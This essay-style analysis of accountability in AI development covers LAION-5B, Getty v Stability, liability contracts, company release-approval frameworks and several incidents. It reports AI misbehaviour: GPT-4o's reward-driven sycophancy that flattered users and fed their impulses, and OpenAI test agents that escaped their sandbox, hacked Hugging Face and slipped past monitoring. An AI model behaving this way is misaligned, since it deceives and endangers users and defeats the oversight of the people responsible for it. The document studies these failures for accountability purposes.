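The defence fails completely for the images of child sexual abuse that Knowing Machines reports in LAION-5B. LAION's filter for illegal content had missed them, so users could not make an informed choice to leave them out. No research purpose entitles a volunteer group to publish a list that includes such images. Outsiders could discover the images because the dataset was open, whereas a company could hold the same images in a private dataset without anyone else knowing. But the open dataset also gave everyone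 the addresses. LAION can protect the children from further downloads through its list by removing the links, but it cannot erase earlier copies or change models that people have already trained.

Those models can also produce new abusive images. Kamachee and Casper (2025) include the misuse of Stable Diffusion in a history of AI-generated sexual images, and find that developers rarely report what they have done to reduce such risks. That makes it hard for a company choosing an open model to judge how careful its developer was.

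### What the Getty judgment decided

The judge, Joanna Smith, had to decide whether Stability had released version 1 on the CompVis pages. Getty argued that the company had raised money on the model, planned its launch and treated it as its own product. Smith read the messages as evidence of a collaboration in which Stability provided funding and publicity and CompVis published its own work. Under English law, funding or even commissioning what someone else does doesn't make a company directly liable for infringing copyright or trade marks.

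The judgment shows that the division of work Baio described can protect a company in court. The court did not decide whether Stability was jointly liable with CompVis, because Getty had expressly chosen not to argue that it was.

The protection did not cover Stability's own services, and Stability accepted that it had offered the same versions through them. Its models generated some pictures with distorted Getty watermarks because the training images had included watermarks. Stability argued that the users who had asked for these pictures were responsible for them. According to the law firm Bristows, the judge held Stability responsible instead, because the watermarks depended on training data over which it had "absolute control and responsibility". Under that reasoning, Stability would also struggle to blame LAION.

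The case did not settle whether training a product on LAION's pictures is lawful. Getty dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. At a later hearing in the High Court of Justice (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*), the judge, Smith, ordered wording to prevent any suggestion that she had ruled on that question. She dismissed Getty's remaining copyright claim, which treated the model itself as an infringing copy, but gave Getty permission to appeal.

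### How contracts move the burden

Getty was not a party to the agreements under which each group passed the data and the model to the next. Those agreements mostly protect the supplier from the recipient.

Free software and data usually come "as is", meaning the supplier makes no promises about their quality. The licence on LAION-5B has such a term. If the laboratory in the pharmacy case trained on free data that turned out to be full of bad medical advice, it could not sue the dataset's creators for breaking a promise about quality. This is reasonable for volunteers who charge nothing, since few of them would publish anything if a company could make them pay for its failed product.

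Research-only terms withhold permission for commercial use. LAION could have used such terms to turn its advice into a condition, but they bind only people who accept them. People who downloaded the leaked weights of Llama had never filled in Meta's access form. Meta may have other legal rights against them, but it would have to find and sue them. A developer that gives a file to many people it barely knows should expect one of them to share it. Requiring a form may help to identify who broke the rules, but it does not prove that the developer released the model carefully.

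Some licences allow most uses, including commercial ones, but forbid particular harmful ones. Stable Diffusion's original licence is one example. Anyone who passes that model on must include the licence, and anyone who offers it as a service must make the licence available to users. In theory, the restrictions therefore also apply to people who have no direct contact with the developer.

The licence conditions for Stable Diffusion version 1 are hard to enforce. The licence named Rombach, Esser and other contributors as the copyright owners, so they could take action against someone who broke its conditions. But a few researchers can hardly police a model that people had downloaded more than 200,000 times by October 2022. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image has a much stronger reason to act, but she is not a party to the licence and normally cannot enforce it.

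Contracts for paid services often include a liability cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other. Suppose the pharmacy chain pays the laboratory $40,000 a year, their contract caps the laboratory's liability at one year's fees, and a court orders the chain to pay the injured woman $900,000. Even if the laboratory was mostly at fault, the chain can recover no more than $40,000 from it under the contract and has to cover the other $860,000.

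An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims, and it can protect either side of a contract. The laboratory might promise to pay if a photographer sues the pharmacy chain over a picture the model generated, since business customers may otherwise be afraid to use the model. The same contract might require the chain to pay if anyone sues the laboratory over the chatbot. If the woman sued the laboratory and won $900,000, the laboratory could demand the whole sum from the chain.

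An indemnity from customers can undo a court's attempt to put the loss on the party best placed to prevent it. A laboratory that can pass its losses to customers has less reason to pay for better testing. But the indemnity only protects the laboratory if the customer can afford to pay, so a laboratory that sells to small companies still has some reason to be careful.

None of these terms binds the woman in her claim against the laboratory, because a contract generally binds only its parties and she had no contract with the dataset's authors, the three researchers or the laboratory. Her negligence claim depends on a duty that the law imposes, so the laboratory cannot defeat it by showing that the pharmacy chain agreed to accept all the risk. She may have clicked to accept the chain's own terms before using the chatbot, but many legal systems do not let a business exclude liability for carelessly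 injuring a customer.

Even so, the terms may affect her case. A clear warning to the pharmacy chain could help the laboratory show that it had taken reasonable care, but it could also help her show that the laboratory had foreseen the danger. LAION's volunteers would face the same difficulty, since they could hardly claim not to have foreseen harm from a use they had called unsafe. If she sues only a small company whose supplier has capped its liability, she may win and still not be paid in full.

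### The brief against disclaimers

Disclaimers have much more effect if legislators accept them in place of public duties. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed requirements for developers of general-purpose AI. But a developer could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

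The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published a brief against this exception on 14 April 2023, according to Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023). The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 individuals and institutions that signed in support. Irene Solaiman, one of the brief's lead authors, was policy director at Hugging Face, which had sponsored LAION-5B and hosted Stable Diffusion.

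In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), Kak, Myers West and colleagues argued that a disclaimer "buried in technical documentation" would let large developers easily escape responsibility and discourage them from looking for problems. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which usually fail to tell people how a company uses their data. Companies that build on a model often cannot inspect its training data or find the gaps in its developer's tests. Making them wholly liable would punish them for choices that only the developer could control. The brief therefore called for developers to run certain checks before release, whatever the model's intended use.

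The laboratory's one-line warning in the pharmacy case was this kind of disclaimer. The laboratory might have had trouble claiming that it had no reason to expect misuse, because of its safety team's report. A laboratory that had never tested the model could have made that claim more easily, so the exception would have favored developers who knew less about their models.

The brief goes too far in claiming that only developers can address certain harms. The pharmacy chain could have sent risky questions to a pharmacist without changing the model. Kak and colleagues' claim is more convincing for faults that nobody downstream can see, such as a gap in the training data.

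The brief also deals mainly with large, well-resourced companies. Open Future points out that it gives no separate consideration to open-source AI, and its argument is hard to apply to unpaid volunteers. If LAION had to check every possible use of its data, it would probably publish nothing, and research on such datasets would go back to the few companies that own them. LAION could meet a smaller duty. Its volunteers had already tagged 3% of the images as sexual, so they could have left those out of the standard download and given the full version to researchers who explained why they needed it.

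## Safety teams and the decision to release

LAION's volunteers could warn companies against using their data in products, but they could not stop them. Safety teams inside large AI companies are often in a similar position, because someone more senior decides whether to launch a model. Several companies have published their rules for that decision, so outsiders can see who formally has the power to stop a release.

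### From test results to a launch

After a launch that went wrong, OpenAI gave an unusually full account of its usual checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the model to see whether anything seems wrong, which they call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mostly test for harm a malicious user could do, but also cover answers about suicide and health. If the results look good, the company tries the model on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the existing version.

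In early 2025, only some of these results could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block launches.

The most powerful models go through a second set of tests, for catastrophic harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), OpenAI tracks whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up its own improvement. Staff send the results to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a "High" model, which could significantly increase an existing danger. If a model is "Critical", meaning it could create a new kind of danger, the safeguards must be in place while the company is still developing it. The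 committee can then recommend a launch or ask for more tests or stronger safeguards.

These thresholds are for disasters. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how the company complies with new laws in California and the EU. The severe harms the document covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The harm from the missing warnings in the pharmacy case would be far below that level, so the ordinary tests would have to catch them.

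### Who can refuse

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot refuse a launch. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The board can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company resolves any safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments.

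At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power. Under the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive both approve the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. They also decide on the development and release plans that follow from it. They must then send the report and their colleagues' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management.

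According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, approves model releases, while other groups review the applications that use those models. Separate reviews could help with a case like the pharmacy's, because the application's reviewers can ask who the customers are. But those reviewers need to know what the forum found about the model.

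Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires approval from "the appropriate governance function" before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities. The document does not identify that function or its members, so an outsider could not tell from the framework whom to ask if a release went badly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the governance section thin and notes how much the framework relies on internal judgement.

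| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, which can reverse a decision; its safety committee, which can delay a release |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and staff who comment on the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval some decisions require |
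| Google | Expert reviewers | Launch Review forum for models; other reviews for applications | Unnamed, through "escalation procedures" |

All three companies also allow some version of the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. If a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, one more such model may add little risk. OpenAI can relax its safeguards for this reason only if overall risk does not rise meaningfully, it admits the change publicly and it stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic needs the approval of its board and the Trust when this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Google DeepMind includes other companies' models among the factors it considers. The argument can be correct about risk, but each company can make it about the others, and safeguards may then fall everywhere without anyone deciding that they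 should.

### A threshold that changed something

A safety team that wants to delay a release can cite published thresholds. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

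Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a wider pause, which it attributed to the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, and it was preparing stronger safeguards for the model's release.

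OpenAI lost time and money because of the pause, so it is fair evidence that a threshold can affect what a company does. It is weaker evidence that a safety team can force a company to stop, because the leaders who could have overruled the team agreed with the pause. The framework was also incomplete when OpenAI needed it. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level first, and OpenAI announced the revision afterwards.

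One of OpenAI's new rules lets staff act without waiting for an executive. Automated monitors now watch training and testing that involve tools. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas a safety team arguing against a launch usually has to prove a danger. But it applies only to activity inside the company and gives nobody a veto over a product.

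A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and moved away from such firm commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite by someone at the company, says Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding.

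That defence is accurate about the wording, but it doesn't help a safety researcher who joined because of the promise. Under the old rule, a finding that protections were inadequate should have led to a pause. Under the new one, Anthropic commits to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. The researcher's job is the same, but the same finding now does less to commit Anthropic to a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic believed it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

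### How the GPT-4o update got through

None of these processes was designed for the failure that OpenAI had in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, and it also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

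The sycophancy came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had made several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and each looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse, but had no evidence that this was widespread.

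OpenAI's first public statement was shorter. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces a passage in which the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The A/B result should have carried less weight, because training had rewarded the model partly for pleasing users, and a model trained that way was likely to pass a test of whether users liked it.

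OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and nobody was assigned to check new versions for it. The company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

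The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not call it sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions, despite favourable measurements. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

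OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so many users could not have known why ChatGPT had started agreeing with them so warmly.

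OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some versions early and promised to describe the known limitations of even small updates.

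These are sensible changes, and the second statement was candid by the industry's standards. The developer Willison (2025), who had found the first statement thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage. But OpenAI did not name the person or post responsible for the decision, and wrote only that "we" decided to launch. Thompson made the same complaint about the commission on the attacks of 11 September. A reader cannot tell whether the person who approved the update had spoken to the uneasy testers or seen only a summary, nor who can now block a launch because of a model's personality. These details matter more now that people are suing OpenAI over harm that they attribute to GPT-4o.

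Based on the facts OpenAI has given, the testers deserve little of the blame. They reported that something was wrong, and although their warning was vague, the company had not given them a test for sycophancy. More of the fault belongs to whoever decided that such a report could not outweigh an A/B test, and to whoever left the research on emotional reliance out of the launch process.

### Gemini, Grok and a test in India

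In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI accepted that the decision to release was its own. After other failures, companies and commentators have blamed particular groups of employees.

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and female American founding fathers. Mind Matters (2024) relayed a report that quoted a former Google researcher calling the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it". The report blamed a corporate culture that put ideology before excellence. The technology newsletter Stratechery accused Google of timidity and described it as long sensitive to accusations of bias. Both criticisms point towards the ethics and bias staff, whose job was to worry about such accusations.

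Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, replied in TIME that the company had not applied what such teams teach. These teams start by listing the ways people might use a system, then consider who could benefit or suffer in each case. Someone who asks for a picture of a doctor needs something different from someone who asks for a picture of a German soldier in 1943. Gemini's makers seem to have planned for the first request, where a model trained on skewed data might show only white men, but forgotten the second.

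The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* gives a technical explanation that fits hers. Retraining a model on better data is often impractical, so companies may use software that quietly adds words to a user's request before the model receives it. According to the article, nobody outside Google knew for certain whether Gemini worked this way, but the pictures suggested that it did. A rule that adds words about diversity to every request takes little work to write, but it easily goes wrong.

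Mitchell was not a neutral witness. According to TIME, she says Google forced her out after a critical paper in 2020, while Google said it had fired her for breaking its code of conduct. Her argument is still better than the one she was answering. To blame the ethics staff, a critic would need to show that they had asked for this behaviour and had the power to insist on it, and their concern about bias shows neither.

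xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, explained two failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025 in different ways. In May, when Grok kept raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July, when it praised Hitler, the company blamed code surrounding the model and not the model itself.

Both explanations may be true, but xAI would still be responsible. If one employee could change the instructions of a public chatbot without review, someone senior had failed to require one. The employee was able to release the change but was not authorised to do so. The distinction between the model and the surrounding code might matter if two companies had made them, but xAI was responsible for both. In January 2026 there was an outcry over the widespread use of Grok to produce sexualised images of real people. This is even harder to attribute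 to one person's edit, because users were getting what they asked for from a feature that xAI had chosen to offer.

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI in 2025 for launching a new version of Grok without publishing its safety tests. They worked for competitors, so their criticism calls for some caution, but outsiders could easily check whether xAI had published the tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists xAI among twelve developers with a published safety policy. Having a policy is therefore a low standard, and it does not show that staff can enforce the policy.

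Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to approve releases of their most powerful models, but Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India before the board had approved it. If the board's members did not know about the test, it would be unfair to blame them for it. Once they found out, they would still have had to decide what to do, and it would be fair to blame them if they then stayed silent.

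### Does an adviser share the blame?

These cases suggest that people should be responsible only for what they have the authority to decide. This follows from Porter and colleagues' requirement that a duty must be achievable, so a tester who cannot stop a launch should not have a duty to stop it. By the same principle, an executive who makes the final decision remains responsible for it and cannot pass that responsibility back to the team whose advice was optional.

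Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a rough idea of how much a safety team's responsibility depends on its authority. Suppose a chief executive will launch a model if either the safety team recommends it or the sales team presses hard enough. Both happen, and the model injures someone. The safety team's recommendation has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the launch would have depended on it if the sales team had not pressed. If the safety team had advised against the launch and the chief executive had gone ahead under pressure from sales, its advice would have a degree of 0. If the launch had needed the safety team's signature and the team had signed, the degree would be 1.

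An advisory team can share responsibility for harm when it gives the wrong advice, and its share is larger if it also has the right to refuse a release. But if a team approved a release after careful tests that missed an unforeseeable fault, it may deserve no blame, even though it contributed fully to the harm.

Applied too literally, the principle would excuse advisers too easily. The tester in the pharmacy case had no authority over the launch, but he controlled what he tested and how clearly he reported it. If he had reported the missing warnings in an appendix because he expected the executives to ignore them, he would share the blame for the executives' ignorance. A safety team could also protect itself from blame by objecting to every launch, but executives would soon learn to ignore its objections, including any that were justified.

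A company can also misuse an officer's signature. An officer who must approve a launch by the next morning and expects to be fired for refusing is close to being what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report possible breaches of its policy from retaliation. But a Responsible Scaling Officer who refuses to approve a plan isn't reporting a breach, so the promise may not cover the refusal. The officer's blame for approving a launch depends a good deal on whether they could have refused.

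### Staying after being overruled

Suppose the executives read the tester's report and launch the chatbot anyway, and the tester stays at the laboratory. Staying does not make him a cause of a launch that has already happened. Some critics of safety work would object that he is still helping the company, because it can point to his team as proof that its products are safe. On this view, good safety staff make a careless company more dangerous, since customers trust it more than they should.

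Companies do cite safety work to promote their models. In its *Progress Report*, Google calls Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and mentions assessments by several independent evaluators and early access for the UK AI Security Institute. That passage does not give the evaluators' findings, so a reader could easily mistake the list of names for endorsements, although someone who tests a model may well have found serious problems with it.

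The charge is strongest when the company's public claims differ from what its safety staff know. If the laboratory advertised its chatbot as tested for medical safety, the tester would know that the claim was misleading and that his work made it believable. He would have a duty to object, at least inside the company. If the laboratory instead published his finding about the missing warnings along with the other test results, his work would make customers more careful.

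Those who stay usually reply that leaving removes a check. The GPT-4o case gives this some support. The uneasy testers did not stop the launch, but OpenAI later used their reports to explain what its measurements had missed, and changed its rules as a result. If they had resigned over an earlier dispute, the company might have had only favorable results to consider that week. The Gemini case may be an example of what happens without such people, though nobody outside Google can know whether Mitchell's team would have caught the fault.

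The reply also suits anyone who wants to keep a well-paid job, and it can justify staying indefinitely. It is more convincing from someone who can point to a launch that changed because of their advice. A tester whose last five warnings changed nothing is no longer much of a check, and may do more good by leaving and explaining why.

That choice is fairer when staff can find out what happened to their advice and speak about it. OpenAI's framework lets employees ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. They can then compare the recommendations with what the company did, so those who stay have less excuse for not knowing when leadership ignored the advice. Anthropic has promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or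 former staff from raising safety concerns in public. An employee there who stays silent about a danger cannot easily blame such an agreement, though fear of damaging their career can keep them silent just as effectively.

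## Safety staff and outside evaluators when something has gone wrong

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, the site that had hosted GPT-4chan and Stable Diffusion. OpenAI's own staff and three outside researchers it invited to investigate knew the most about the failure. Both groups depended on the company, the staff for their jobs and the researchers for the evidence.

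### A harm that needed no release

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just launched, and a more capable research prototype that it had never meant to release. It had left off the safeguards it uses in products to find out how well the models could hack. That is a reasonable way to run such a test, since safeguards can hide what a model would do for someone who bypassed them.

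But most of the checks AI companies have designed come before a launch, and this harm happened without one. When LeCun argued that bias matters more in a product than in a paper, he assumed that research mostly stays in the laboratory. In this case, OpenAI's test involved Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

California's law on the most powerful models, SB 53, has a similar gap. It gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the requirement covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for reporting an incident that this law did not require it to report. It was also under pressure, because Hugging Face had announced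 the break-in five days earlier and its co-founder Clément Delangue said the company had suspected a leading AI laboratory, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

### What staff saw beforehand

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. In late May, one of the company's teams had seen an AI agent reach the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, and the tests resumed after some repairs. The people leading the response did not know how significant the team's May observations were.

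In the pharmacy case, knowledge and control were split between two companies, but here they were split within one company, which could have fixed that split without a contract or a new law. Whether the on-call staff deserve blame depends on what they knew on 27 June and whether they could stop a test without asking anyone. More of the fault may lie with whoever was supposed to make sure that a warning from one team reached the others. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it had detected and handled the problem.

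According to OpenAI, its own monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. California has since sued, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Both accounts may be true if Hugging Face's public announcement counts as informing OpenAI, but they give very different impressions of how well OpenAI was watching its models.

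### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI asked two research organisations to examine the incident: METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on the same day as the company. They explained the terms of their access in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

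OpenAI was generous in some respects. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice when they raised questions or found gaps in the data. It also gave them more than a thousand unredacted records of what individual agents had done. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis.

OpenAI also limited what the researchers could review. Fortune (2026) reported that they could look only at the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs were out of scope. The researchers could explain in detail what the models had done, but it was not their job to find out why staff had let the tests continue after the alert on 27 June.

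OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. The researchers negotiated a statement at the front saying that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. This safeguard is useful because readers can see when to be suspicious.

In a footnote, METR also acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a damaging report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. Its researchers wrote that this concern had influenced judgement calls during drafting and editing, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions. Few investigators are so frank about their incentives, but readers still cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without this pressure.

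A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for this, not the researchers. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and to decide what they publish. METR has since asked for more access as well. The Decoder reported that METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data to see how often similar incidents happened during training.

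Public officials can ask questions that an invited evaluator cannot. On 3 August, 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California went further and issued subpoenas. It alleges that OpenAI responded with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, while admitting that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. If they are true, the subpoenas have so far produced less information about the incident than METR got by invitation, so legal power does not guarantee a better investigation.

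### Three dismissals

At the start of October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. They were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. The three published a joint letter on 8 October, and each posted a separate explanation online.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said a manager had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets. He denied this and called the stated reasons a pretext. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing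 an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. All three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including keeping outside evaluators and preserving people's ability to monitor what models do. It said in a statement that its work required "a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*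 (2026). METR declined to comment.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts from what the two sides have published. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private, including the employees' own privacy, and a company that builds models able to break into other companies does need strict rules about information, which should apply to safety staff too. In Wang's case, being able to open a mailbox is different from having permission to read it, but neither side has made public what she opened or when.

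Korbak's complaint raises a problem even if OpenAI is right about the rules. A person who has to explain an incident to outsiders while also protecting the company's secrets has duties that can conflict, and this is fair only if someone has told them clearly what they may disclose. OpenAI could have told each of the three in writing which rule they had broken and when, without telling the public. Colleagues who hear only about a loss of trust cannot tell what they must avoid, so their safest course is to say less to everyone.

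### Google and the paper on language models

Google had a similar dispute before OpenAI did. Timnit Gebru, who had argued with LeCun over PULSE, left Google in December 2020 after product leaders and others at the company objected to a paper she had written with colleagues. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb the prejudices of their training text and produce fluent passages that people may trust too much. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that she and her colleagues had not left enough time for internal review. Gebru asked who had objected and set conditions for staying. Google treated her reply as a resignation and accepted it at once, but she says the company fired her.

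Companies may reasonably review what their researchers publish, and Dean's criticisms were ones any reviewer might make. This review was a problem because people responsible for products helped judge a paper about the dangers of those products, and the author could not find out who they were.

Both companies gave a procedural reason, and in both cases the researchers said the real reason was their criticism or their contact with outsiders. Gebru's paper appeared in 2021, so anyone can read it and decide whether Dean's objections justified withdrawing it. OpenAI's accusations concern confidential information, so they are much harder for outsiders to check and for the accused to answer.

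### What protects staff who speak

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, and the signatories pointed out that many risks from AI do not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to accept open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who makes confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

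Part of this became a legal requirement in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. A developer of the most powerful models may not punish certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person reporting what they are doing in response. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person without the report. This burden of proof would matter a great deal in a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where the company holds most of the evidence about its motives.

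However, SB 53 protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a danger by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. METR's researchers are not covered, because they are not OpenAI's employees. To be protected, an employee must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. Neither METR nor a journalist is on that list, so SB 53 would not obviously help Korbak if OpenAI did dismiss him for the way he talked to METR.

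The danger must also be on the scale of the disasters that OpenAI's governance framework covers. If an employee had warned the state in June that the tests were unsafe, they would have needed reasonable grounds to expect harm on that scale, but the most likely harm was a break-in at another company.

### An order to disclose

If employees cannot safely report an incident, the government can require the company to report it. On 29 September, the White House issued an executive order and announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised cooperation over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Ten days later, the administration took a harder line. The president's AI task force said that all such companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, and that this "notification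 and remediation process is not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

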